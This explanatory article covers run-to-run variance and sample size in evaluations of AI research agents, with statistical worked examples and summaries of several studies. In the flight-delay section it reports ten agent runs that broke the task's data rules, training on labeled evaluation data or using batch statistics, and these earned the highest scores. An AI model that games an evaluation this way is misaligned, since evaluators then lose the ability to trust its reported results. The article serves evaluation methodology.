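# Run-to-run variance and sample size in evaluations of AI research agents

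## What is being measured, and why one run is a sample

An AI research agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can write code, run experiments and act on the results for hours or days without a person directing each step. Evaluators give such agents open-ended projects (train a better classifier, make a program faster, answer an unsettled research question) and score the results. People use these scores to forecast AI progress, and companies use them to choose between products. But two runs of the same agent on the same project, with identical settings, can produce very different results, which is called run-to-run variance. How badly this variance misleads an evaluator depends on the sample size, meaning the number of runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka observe in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) that many evaluations of coding agents report only one or a few attempts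 per task.

### A run from start to finish

*AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 long tasks, each with the same five parts. An instruction states the goal in ordinary language. The environment is an isolated computer with a codebase that contains a working but deliberately poor solution for the agent to improve. A verifier, hidden from the agent, scores the finished work on inputs the agent never saw. A human-written reference solution, also hidden, helps set the scoring scale; on some tasks, the starting code scores 0 and work as good as the reference scores 1. A time budget limits each attempt to between 2 and 12 hours, depending on the task.

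Within that budget, the agent repeatedly proposes a change, writes the code, runs it, reads the measurement, and decides what to try next. The program that keeps this loop going is called the scaffold, or the harness in some papers. It shows the model the current state of the work, executes the model's commands, and adds the results to the model's input for the next turn.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) includes a condensed log of one such run. Each task gives an agent ten hours on one H100, a data-center graphics processor, to raise a small base model's score on a chosen test. A base model is a language model that has not yet been trained to follow instructions. The agent gets a script to measure the score but no starter code. In the logged run, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, had to raise the score of Google's Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a set of short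 Python functions to complete.

The agent first measured the untrained model on 20 problems and got 0 percent. It searched the web for training data, wrote a training script with a filter to keep test problems out, and started two passes over 203,178 examples. The command timed out after five hours and 43 minutes, with the job 38 percent done. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and one pass, and that job finished. A missing configuration file then blocked the evaluation, so the agent found and downloaded the file, and measured 28.7 percent on 150 problems. In the last 48 minutes it trained again on 30,000 examples, reached 37.3 percent, and saved that model as its final one. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees.

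The evaluator records a single score for this run, 37.3. The setup did not force the agent to start with a training job that could not finish in time. If it had started with 20,000 examples, it would have had most of a working day left for refinement and might have scored much higher. It might also have accepted a mediocre early result and stopped.

### One configuration, many possible runs

A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, from the first prompt to the final artifact. The configuration is everything the evaluator holds fixed across repeats: model, scaffold, prompt, tools and budget. Each independent repeat is called a seed. The word comes from the number that starts a random-number generator, but in agent evaluations it often just means another run. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's main experiments, for example, the seed number was a label that no code read.

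*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) describes a run of system M on task x as a trajectory τ, the record of every action and its result. Language models generate text partly at random, and tools and starting conditions can vary too, so τ is a random variable with distribution P_M(τ | x). The evaluator assigns each trajectory a score, e(τ). A fixed configuration therefore determines a distribution of trajectories, and so a distribution of scores. Repeating the run draws a new score from that distribution. Most claims about an agent concern a property of the distribution, usually its average, which a single score estimates poorly.

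*SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports a case in which one model attempted the same office-software task three times, with the environment reset to an identical state each time, and its scores ranged from 0.000 to 0.679. An evaluator who ran the task only once could have reported either a total failure or a substantial success.

Single runs also make comparisons unreliable. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes testing a baseline and a second configuration once each on five coding tasks. The second configuration led by 0.054, largely because it scored 0.300 higher on one task. When Jarmak then ran everything three times, both configurations scored 0.800 on that task every time, so most of the original gap came from one unlucky baseline run. The overall lead shrank to 0.0035, too small to distinguish from zero with five tasks.

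### The statistical terms, with an example

Suppose an evaluator runs one configuration five times on a task like the HumanEval one, and the runs end at 30, 30, 40, 50 and 50 percent. The average is 40. The run-to-run standard deviation, the typical distance of one run from that average, is 10 points (found by squaring the five distances, adding them, dividing by four and taking the square root). It is a property of the agent on this task, so more runs estimate it more precisely but do not make it smaller.

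The standard error, which is the uncertainty of the average, does get smaller with more runs. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. Here that is 10/√5, or about 4.5 points. The evaluator can use it to build a 95 percent confidence interval. If the whole experiment were repeated many times, 95 percent of the intervals built this way would contain the true average. With only five runs, the interval extends 2.78 standard errors on each side of the average, from about 28 to 52 percent. This is a wide interval, even though the five runs could take 50 hours on one machine.

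Suppose this agent's true average is 40, a rival's is 45, and both have a run-to-run standard deviation of 10. The effect size, which is the true difference divided by that standard deviation, is 0.5. If the evaluator runs each arm (each of the two configurations in the comparison) five times and applies the usual t-test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the study has about an 11 percent chance of detecting the difference. This probability is called the study's power. With one run per arm, the weaker agent would score higher about 36 percent of the time.

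These figures assume that scores follow a bell curve, but agents' scores may not. Jarmak warns that their results can split between complete success and early failure, in which case no run may score near an average of 40. The size of the problem is realistic, though. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on improving a program that predicts flight delays. Results varied more between identical runs of a typical pairing than average results did between pairings.

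### Three questions that need different samples

One genuine success shows that an agent can do a task, but a string of failures is much weaker evidence that it can't. An agent that succeeds in 10 percent of its runs will fail ten times in a row about 35 percent of the time, and an evaluator needs 29 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing such an agent succeed at least once. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) explicitly focuses on whether an agent can ever succeed. It treats its benchmark as a probe for discoveries rather than a leaderboard, because its goal is to find out whether the best run contains a new scientific insight.

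An agent's average score across runs measures how well it usually does. The standard error of that average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

Showing that one agent is better than another takes even more runs. The difference between their average scores carries the uncertainty of both averages, so with equal spreads and equal numbers of runs, its standard error is about 1.4 times that of either average. The difference is also smaller, because two good agents tend to score closer to each other than to the starting code, and halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that keeping the best rule-abiding result of three attempts reliably gave a better flight-delay program, but telling apart the agents they observed would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

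An evaluator who uses data collected for one of these questions to answer another can rank models in the wrong order. Xu and colleagues ran every model three times per task and reported both the average score and the best of the three. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Kimi K2.6 on the average (0.50 to 0.46) but slightly lower on the best run (0.59 to 0.60).

### Choosing what to work on

An agent's final score depends on both its prioritization quality, which is how well it chooses which directions to pursue, continue or drop, and how well it carries them out. In the HumanEval run, repairing the missing file was a matter of execution, while starting with an oversized training job was poor prioritization because it was a bad use of ten hours.

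*Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026) formally defines an action as one research decision, either to start a particular investigation or to stop. All the model calls, experiments and revisions that carry out the investigation are part of the transition from one state of the project to the next. By this definition, a run with thousands of tool calls may contain only a handful of decisions.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) builds the same separation into its experiment. The model under test, the Researcher, may only describe experiments and interpret their results. A fixed second agent, the Coder, writes and runs the code. *TasteVal* scores the Researcher by compute efficiency. If a human expert needs 40 processor-hours to reach a result and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Since every Researcher works with the same Coder, differences in coding skill don't affect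 the comparison, although the Coder's own randomness still adds to the spread in scores.

Choosing well involves both having good ideas and recognizing them. Researchers often call this combination taste, which Akhbari divides into two parts. Generative taste is the rate at which a system proposes novel lines of work before it receives any score. Evaluative taste is how closely the score a system optimizes matches the true quality of its work. The distinction matters because a different model or more varied starting ideas may fix a lack of novelty, while a misleading score needs a better evaluator.

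Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, measured how well agents propose experiments separately from how well they judge them. Six models each read recent papers, proposed five small experiments per paper and ranked them by promise. A separate agent then attempted every experiment, regardless of rank. Model auditors and novelty judges rated 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new. An agent's first choice was the auditors' favorite in 38 percent of cases, against 20 percent for a random pick. But its advantage over the experiment the agent had written down first was 3 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −8 to 15, so the rankings could add nothing or help a fair amount. Kanke's single run of each condition also can't show how much a second run would have changed the proposals or their order. The study tested agents' judgment before any results existed, which differs somewhat from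 Akhbari's evaluative taste, a term for the component that scores finished work.

### Why long runs are hard to measure

An evaluator with 1,000 independent exam questions can run a model through them once and, if accuracy is near 50 percent, estimate it with a standard error of 1.6 points, because chance errors on single questions largely cancel. Evaluations that use long research tasks have far fewer tasks to average over. Jaffe and Sherburn have eight, each of which took about 30 hours to design and build. Their best model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused one task and made six runs on each of the others, 42 in all, with up to 40 hours of H100 time per run. Its multiplier was 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. So the model beat the best human attempts, but the margin could be anywhere from slight to more than fourfold. Part of the interval's width comes from having so few tasks,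 and running more seeds on the same tasks would not remove that part.

Cost also limits the number of seeds. Rank and colleagues could afford three runs per task only for frontier agents in their developers' own scaffolds, and ran most other configurations once per task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) allowed six days and $3,000 in model fees for each main run. They did five runs in total, including pilots, on two research questions.

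Their logs also show how early a long run can be decided. The agents had to answer the central question of an unpublished paper, whose authors then graded the result. The engineering went well, and the authors thought the opening hypotheses resembled their own first ideas, but the agents rejected good hypotheses after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Another discarded six approaches within fourteen hours and never changed direction again, though more than 100 hours remained. Hundreds of later experiments and many rounds of revision elaborated a decision from the first day. Such a run provides plenty of evidence about engineering skill, but it is close to a single observation of how an agent chooses a direction, since everything after the early commitment depends on it. A further run with a different model and scaffold showed much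 the same failures, which suggests that committing too early is common among these agents, though five runs cannot show how often a repeat would commit to the same approach.

*SaaS-Bench* attributes its wide spreads to this mechanism, because a task with more decision points gives a small early divergence more chances to compound. The effect may be strongest for insight, the ability of most interest here. *Automating ML for Science* compared four runs of one configuration on each of six scientific problems and found that improvements from solid engineering recurred from run to run, while those that depended on an insight varied more.

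## Where the differences between identical runs come from

Two runs with identical settings can diverge at several points in the agent's loop. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) distinguishes these points, which include the model's choice of words, the servers that run the model, and the websites that answer the agent's requests. Research agents add two more sources of variation, the randomness in their experiments and the grading of the outcome.

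### Sampling

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities with the formula p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T), where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the choice favors high scores. A pseudo-random number generator then picks a token according to these probabilities. If two tokens have scores of 2.0 and 1.5 and all others have negligible probability, the first has a probability of 62 percent at a temperature of 1 and 92 percent at 0.2. At temperature 0, the model always takes the token with the highest score.

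Two identical runs soon diverge, even when one token is far more likely than the others at every position. If the most likely token always has a 99 percent probability, two runs will agree on all of their first 100 tokens only about 14 percent of the time. Most of these differences are harmless changes of wording, but some alter a search query or a command, and from then on the two agents have different information.

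In principle, evaluators can control sampling by fixing the random seed, which makes the generator produce the same draws each time. A response is then repeatable if the model, the input and the numerical environment also stay the same, but the numerical environment is the hardest of these to keep fixed.

### Why temperature 0 does not make runs identical

Setting the temperature to 0 removes random sampling but not rounding error. Processors store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the sum. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example: adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ yields 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 yields 0.1.

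The variation between identical runs comes from other users' requests, which the server processes together with the run's own in a batch. The server's software splits up sums differently for different batch sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the same request can get slightly different scores at different times. Another common explanation is that the processor's many cores may finish their shares of a sum in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab rejects it because the computations that produce a model's output almost never depend on that order. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data gave exactly the same result each time.

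A small change in scores can switch the chosen token only where two tokens are nearly tied. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested OpenAI's API with fixed seeds on thousands of responses and found few divergences, concentrated at a small number of token positions. But an agent's run has many positions, and after the first switched token the model continues from different text. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how rounding differences also build up inside the model, passing from layer to layer and from one token to the next until they change the output. In tests of four small models, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the probability of the top token fluctuated roughly four to eleven times as much in the BF16 number format as in FP16, although both use 16 bits.

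Engineers can remove much of this variation with routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving software has begun to adopt them. Results are guaranteed to match only while the model, software and processor stay the same. *DiFR* (2025) points out that real deployments often mix several kinds of processor and software, and an evaluator who uses a model through an API has little control over either.

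*WatchPoint* (2026) incidentally measured how much variation remains in practice at temperature 0. It compared a coding agent working alone with the same agent helped by a simulated user, who stepped in only after a first attempt had failed. First attempts should therefore have had the same results in both configurations, but 113 of 980 tasks (11.5 percent) passed in one configuration and failed in the other. With a second model, 104 of 820 tasks (12.7 percent) did. Rounding may not explain all of these differences, because the agents' working environments could also vary.

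Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report the largest measurement in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software problems from GitHub in which an agent repairs the code and automated tests check the repair. They ran three open-weight models in two scaffolds, once at the temperature each model's developers recommend and once at 0, for twelve configurations. Each configuration attempted all 500 problems ten times, producing 60,000 trajectories in total.

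Within a configuration, the highest of the ten scores exceeded the lowest by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviations, in percentage points, were as follows:

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.5 |
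| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread for any pair of model and scaffold. Each increase in spread, on its own, is small enough to be chance, given ten runs each. Temperature 0 can also make the agent worse. For example, DeepSWE-preview's average in nano-agent fell from 31.4 to 20.4 percent. An evaluator who chooses this setting to reduce the spread may therefore measure a weaker agent, and will still need repeated runs.

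These standard deviations look small because each is for an average over 500 problems. If problems vary independently, a standard deviation of 1.5 points for the average corresponds to about 34 points for a typical problem (1.5 × √500).

### Machines, time limits and changing websites

An agent's commands run on a computer with limited memory and processing power. If a program briefly needs more memory than the limit allows, the system may kill it, and small differences in timing can decide whether that happens.

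gu-log's blog post *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment on how resource limits affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Anthropic kept the Claude model, the scaffold and the tasks the same, and varied only the resource limit. The six settings allowed 1, 1.5, 2, 3 or 5 times each task's specified allocation, or set no limit. The post reports that scores were 6 percentage points higher with no limit than at the strictest setting, and that chance alone would produce such a gap less than 1 percent of the time. The infrastructure error rate at the strictest setting was 5.8 percent.

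According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a collection of engineering case studies, raising resources to about three times the specified amount mainly prevented spurious failures, while raising them further helped agents solve more tasks. The second effect changes what the test measures, because an agent with plenty of memory can use methods that would crash on a smaller machine. If evaluators record and enforce the limits, resources are part of the configuration. Otherwise they become a hidden difference between scores that look comparable, which is why gu-log relays the advice to doubt leaderboard gaps below 3 points.

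Websites and software packages also change between runs. In its notes on version 2.1, Terminal-Bench (2026) identified nine tasks whose external dependencies had changed since the benchmark was created, and eight whose resources were too small for at least one valid solution to finish consistently. Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited the same benchmark in *Benchmarks as Software* and found various defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. After repairs, 19 agents' scores rose by up to 12 points, but their ranking barely changed. Such changes therefore matter most when an evaluator compares a new agent's score with one from months earlier. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's approach of first running tasks with ample resources and then choosing limits that don't affect the results. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0.

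A fixed seed can't keep a webpage unchanged or stop a request from timing out. Hydari and Iqbal suggest using snapshots of the environment or recorded tool responses. But recordings help only as long as the agent repeats its earlier requests, because a new search in a second run has no recorded response.

### Randomness in the agent's own experiments

Research agents train models and measure the results, and both steps are noisy. Training usually starts from random weights and shuffles its examples. Even when the starting weights and example order are fixed, rounding and parallel processing can change the trained model. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* cites three studies from 2020 to 2022 in which such implementation details alone caused about as much variation as a new random seed. Testing on a limited number of problems adds more variation. The agent in the HumanEval run tested its final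 model on 150 problems, which gives an accuracy near 37 percent a standard error of about 4 points.

The agent acts on these measurements, so noise in them changes what it does next. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) follows one agent that worked on the design of an image classifier for about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours. The agent proposed one change at a time and trained the altered network. If the altered network was more accurate than the current best design (the champion), it became the new champion. Otherwise the agent reverted the change. The research brief suggested testing results across several seeds, but the agent never proposed doing so on its own.

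During one long plateau, the agent tried 29 changes and accepted six, with an average gain of 0.17 percentage points. Suppose the accuracy of the same network varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. A change that did nothing would then appear to gain 0.17 points or more in about one in five fresh comparisons of one run with another. Some of the accepted gains could therefore have been due to luck, and every later experiment built on those changes.

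### The grader

A program can compute test accuracy the same way every time, but open-ended work often needs a judge. The judge is usually another language model, and its verdicts can vary for the same reasons the agent's actions do.

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ToolSandBox*, measured the two kinds of noise separately. Their benchmark has 258 scenarios in which an agent uses images and simulated apps to carry out a user's requests. Another model plays the user, and a Claude 4.5 Sonnet judge passes or fails each attempt. When they repeated the whole process three times for two agents, the standard deviation of the success rate was 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. When the judge graded one fixed set of each agent's attempts three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79.

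The full repeats already include the judge's noise, because the judge graded each new set of attempts. The variances (squared standard deviations) of independent noise sources add, so GPT-5.4's total variance of 1.46 would consist of 0.90 from the judge and 0.56 from the agent and the simulated user. For Kimi, subtracting the judge's variance from the total gives a negative variance, which is impossible. Three repeats are too few to estimate these variances reliably. With three values from a bell curve, the 95 percent interval for a standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it. Ma and colleagues conclude that both sources are small compared with the gaps between tiers of models, but their figures are also compatible with the judge contributing as much noise as the agent.

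Switching judges had a larger effect. Claude 4.5 Opus succeeded in 48.8 percent of scenarios with the Sonnet judge and 58.5 percent with a Qwen judge. Regrading with the same judge can't reveal this kind of error, since it shifts every repeat in the same direction.

### How a small difference grows

Bjarnason and colleagues also compared pairs of runs token by token. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were token 9 and token 32. The runs typically diverged within the first 1 percent of their length.

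In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B attempted the same change to Django, a framework for building websites, and wrote the same first 93 tokens. The first run then continued with a plan to search for the relevant piece of code, and the second with a plan to check the source code more generally. In the first run, the model searched a single file, inserted its new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, studied the code more carefully and solved the problem.

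Most early differences in wording matter less, so the first different token is a poor guide to when two runs' outcomes diverged. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, looked instead for the first difference in what the agent did. They studied a deployed system that answers questions about product documentation and decides for itself what to search for and when to stop. They ran 739 questions ten times each and compared every pair of answers to the same question. A judge found that the answers were not equivalent in 8,092 pairs, about 24 percent of the total.

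In 43.9 percent of those pairs, the runs first differed in their searches. The most common difference, found in 20.1 percent of the pairs, was the number of searches the system launched in its first round. For example, on a question about administrative reports, one run opened with four searches and another with three, on somewhat different subjects. Only 18.0 percent of the pairs had matching searches and differed just in the final answer. The exact shares depend on the similarity thresholds that Gupta and colleagues chose, and the first difference is not necessarily the one that changed the answer. Still, runs of this system usually separated during planning, before it wrote anything for the user.

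In a research project, differences also grow because results guide later choices. Suppose two runs each test the same two ideas in small experiments, and by luck the first idea looks better in one run and the second looks better in the other. If each agent then builds on the idea that looked better, the two agents will run hundreds of later experiments on different subjects.

Safdar and Saadeldin's agent kept building on its successes. In the second and third phases of the project, every proposal extended the current best design, and the agent never returned to a discarded one, even during long stretches without improvement. Late in the project, it accepted a new component that raised accuracy on ImageNet, a large image-recognition test, by 0.26 points. Its next five proposals were all variations on that component, and all failed. The agent wrote in its notes that it should switch to a fundamentally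 different approach, but then proposed another variation.

Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this behavior to their rule of keeping only changes that beat the champion, because it forces a search to proceed by small steps from one design. They also saw that the agent itself became cautious after a bold idea failed, even when the rules allowed another. They did not test these explanations by running the agent under different rules.

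A single case can show that an agent can follow its latest success for weeks, but not how often agents do this or whether a second run would have settled on a different design. Safdar and Saadeldin acknowledge that the run-to-run variance is unknown. Following the latest success also doesn't necessarily make runs differ. About 80 percent of the agent's total gain on the first image test came from its first change, which added a standard component. If nearly every run started with that change, those runs would build on the same success. Large differences arise when runs have different early successes and then stick with them.

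### A toy example with two directions

Suppose an agent can pursue direction A, which scores 60 on average, or direction B, which scores 40. It runs one pilot experiment on each, picks whichever looks better and never reconsiders. If each pilot result has a standard deviation of about 21 points, the agent picks A in 75 percent of runs.

After choosing, the agent takes n steps. Each has a random effect with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the final score is the value of the direction plus the average of these effects. The variance of the final score is then

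Var(score) = p(1 − p)(60 − 40)² + 20²/n,

where p is the probability of choosing A. The first term comes from the choice of direction and the second from everything afterward. With p = 0.75, the first term is 75 whatever the value of n.

| Steps after the choice | Standard deviation among runs in the same direction | Standard deviation among all runs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.0 | 13.2 |
| 25 | 4.0 | 9.5 |
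| 100 | 2.0 | 8.9 |
| 400 | 1.0 | 8.7 |

With four steps, the scores from the two directions overlap. With 100 steps, they form two clusters, one mostly between 56 and 64 and the other between 36 and 44. The average over all runs is 55, a score that hardly any run gets. Longer runs make each cluster narrower, but the overall standard deviation cannot fall below 8.7, because all the steps in a run share one choice of direction. If the better direction instead added more to the score at every step, the clusters would move further apart as runs got longer.

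A small sample can miss the second cluster. Three runs will all choose A about 42 percent of the time. When they do, and each run has 100 steps, the evaluator would typically see three scores near 60 that differ by only a few points, and might conclude that the agent is very consistent.

If the agent instead does the extra work before the choice, running four pilots on each direction and comparing the averages, it picks A about 91 percent of the time. The average score rises from 55 to about 58, and the part of the standard deviation that comes from the choice falls from 8.7 to 5.7. An agent that reconsiders its direction later could also move out of the lower cluster.

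## How large the spread is on research tasks

The most detailed evidence on spread comes from a single task. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka made 584 runs of coding agents on the flight-delay problem mentioned earlier, including 52 runs of each of nine configurations. Fifty-two runs are enough to see how one configuration's scores are distributed, which isn't possible with two or three.

### The flight-delay experiments

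The agent receives a working program that predicts whether a US airline flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The program uses XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, and eight facts about each flight, such as the carrier, the route and the departure time. The agent has to rewrite the training code to improve the predictions. It trains on 100,000 flights from 2005 and checks its progress on 100,000 labeled flights from 2006, the evaluation set. After the run, the evaluators retrain the agent's final program and score it on a million other flights from 2006, the holdout, which no agent sees. Each run is limited to 40 counted experiments of up to two minutes each and five hours of processor time.

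The score is the AUC, the probability that the program ranks a random late flight above a random on-time one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and the starting code gets 0.7148. The score has very little measurement noise. With a million test flights, the sampling error is about 0.0005, and retraining a delivered program from scratch changed its score by about 0.0002 in the cases Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka checked. A difference of 0.01 between two runs therefore reflects a real difference in the quality of the programs the agents delivered.

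The first of the three studies paired six scaffolds with six model endpoints (a model as one provider serves it) and ran each pairing three times, for 116 runs including a partial seventh set. On four of the six endpoints, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds' averages was only 1.0 to 1.3 times the typical gap between a single scaffold's best and worst runs. Six equally good scaffolds would produce a ratio of about 0.9 by chance.

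The second study took three of those scaffolds and two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times, for 312 runs. Ten of these runs broke the task's data rules. The rest scored as follows:

| Scaffold and model | Rule-abiding runs | Average AUC | Run-to-run standard deviation | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi, GLM-5.3 Flash | 52 | 0.7361 | 0.0104 | 0.7597 |
| Hermes, GLM-5.3 Flash | 47 | 0.7379 | 0.0112 | 0.7590 |
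| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 Flash | 51 | 0.7400 | 0.0097 | 0.7596 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 52 | 0.7403 | 0.0096 | 0.7578 |
| Hermes, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 49 | 0.7441 | 0.0109 | 0.7663 |
| pi, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 51 | 0.7456 | 0.0125 | 0.7695 |

The six averages span 0.0095, slightly less than the median standard deviation of 0.0107. The gap between the top and bottom rows is still real, because an average over about 50 runs has a standard error of only about 0.0015. But a small study could easily get the order wrong. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared every set of three runs from one pairing with every such set from another pairing on the same model. The pairing with the lower overall average came out ahead in 28 to 44 percent of these comparisons, depending on the two pairings.

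It takes far fewer runs to show that these agents could improve the program at all. One run would almost always have been enough, because all 302 rule-abiding runs beat the starting code, by about 0.026 on average, or 2.4 run-to-run standard deviations.

The third study replaced GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3 and ran the same three scaffolds 52 times each. The average score rose by 0.0091, with a 95 percent interval from 0.0066 to 0.0115. The improvement is clear but slightly smaller than one run-to-run standard deviation. If each model were run only once, the smaller one would score higher 28 percent of the time. The average gain was 0.0152 with the pi scaffold, 0.0067 with Hermes and 0.0055 with OpenCode.

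Within a pairing, runs that used more of their processor-time budget tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.55, where 1 would mean the two orderings match exactly). The 95 runs that used less than a quarter of the budget each carried out all 40 experiments, but with methods that needed less processor time. Some of the spread therefore seems to reflect the agent's choice of method, although an agent whose search is going well may also decide to use more of its budget.

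### Rule-breaking runs and the best of three

The ten excluded runs were a small minority but included the seven highest scores in the second study. Five had added the labeled evaluation flights to their training data and scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293. The other five computed statistics from the batch of flights they were supposed to predict, so each prediction depended on the other flights in the batch. None of them had seen the holdout. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found the violations by tracing how every delivered program used its data, then reading each suspicious case.

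Excluding these runs, about 3 percent of the total, lowers the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 and the median standard deviation by a fifth, from 0.0133 to 0.0107. The gaps between the pairings' averages hardly change. An evaluator with only three runs of a pairing would have had about a 9 percent chance of including a violation, which would probably have been the best run of the three.

The spread between runs matters to anyone who wants a good program and doesn't care which agent is better on average. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated the effect of making several attempts, rejecting any program that breaks the rules, and keeping the one that scores best on the evaluation set. With three attempts instead of one, the median holdout score of the chosen program rises from 0.7412 to 0.7493, a gain of 0.0081 (95 percent interval 0.0063 to 0.0098). With ten attempts, the gain is 0.0136.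 Much of the benefit is protection against a bad run. Going from one attempt to ten raises the 5th percentile of the results by 0.0240 and the 95th by only 0.0076.

The method works here because scores on an evaluation set of 100,000 flights put the runs of a pairing in almost exactly the same order as scores on the holdout. With a noisier test, the highest-scoring run would more often have come first by chance.

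### The same programs on a later year's flights

The evaluation set and the holdout both come from 2006, so an agent could do well by fitting peculiarities of that year. To check for this, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka retrained all 464 scored programs from the second and third studies and tested them on a million flights from 2007.

| Rule-abiding runs | 2006 flights | 2007 flights |
|---|---|---|
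| Average gain over the starting code | 0.0280 | 0.0092 |
| Runs that scored below the starting code | 0 of 446 | 33 of 446 |
| Median run-to-run standard deviation, second study | 0.0107 | 0.0060 |
| Range of the six averages, second study | 0.0095 | 0.0021 |
| Gain from keeping the best of three | 0.0081 | 0.0022 |
| Gain from the larger model | 0.0091 | 0.0027 |

Only a third of the improvement on 2006 flights carried over to 2007 flights. The differences between pairings shrank even more than the differences between identical runs, so the standard deviation among identical runs rose from slightly more than the range of the pairings' averages to nearly three times that range. Within a pairing, runs' scores for the two years had a rank correlation of only 0.38, so many of the best runs on 2006 flights were not among the best on 2007 flights.

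Run-to-run spread therefore depends on the test as well as on the agent and the task. If the evaluators had used only the 2006 flights, their measurement would have been precise but partly specific to that year.

### What share of the variation comes from repetition

The flight-delay pairings were fairly similar to one another. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) instead varied the configuration widely and asked how much of the variation in scores came from these changes and how much from chance.

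Wiedmann and colleagues built four tasks, in which an agent has to estimate the redshift of galaxies (how far their light has been stretched) from images, answer astronomy questions, recognize DNA regions that start gene activity, or predict how RNA strands fold. For each task, the agent's workspace contains a published specialist model, which the agent has to find, work out how to use, and write code to run. They varied how much they told the agent about the specialist model, how the agent reasoned, how firmly the prompt asked it to check its answer, whether it had 5, 10 or 20 minutes, and which of three Qwen3.5 models it ran on. They tested all 432 combinations five times on each task, for a total of 8,640 runs.

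To separate chance from configuration, they split the variance of the scores into two parts. The within-configuration variance, σ²_within, measures how far runs fall from their own configuration's average. The between-configuration variance, σ²_between, measures how far the configurations' true averages fall from one another. The share due to repetition is then

share = σ²_within / (σ²_within + σ²_between).

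The second variance, between configuration averages, needs a correction because the averages would differ somewhat even if all configurations were equally good. Suppose the within-configuration variance is 0.040 and the averages of five runs have a variance of 0.042. Chance alone contributes 0.040/5 = 0.008 of the latter, which leaves 0.034 for real differences between configurations. Run-to-run variation then accounts for 0.040/(0.040 + 0.034), or 54 percent, of the total variance.

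Wiedmann and colleagues found the same figure. Their figure covers the three tasks where the specialist model beats the agent's own model, and only runs that scored clearly above a trivial answer. With all completed runs included, the share is about 61 percent. They report both figures because a few disastrous runs can inflate the variance, but removing runs because of their results can also distort it.

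The 54 percent share of variation due to chance depends on how different the tested configurations are, so the share in another evaluation could differ. Here, some agents received no help and others received a full recipe, a much larger difference than between two competing products. The same calculation on the six flight-delay pairings gives a share of a little over 90 percent because their averages are so close together.

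The standard deviation itself is easier to apply to a new study. Wiedmann and colleagues express it as a percentage of the distance between a trivial score and the specialist model's score. On average it was 11 percent for the DNA task, 13 percent for RNA folding, 18 percent for the astronomy questions and 85 percent for the galaxy images. So the spread can differ almost eightfold even between tasks of similar length in one benchmark with the same set of agents.

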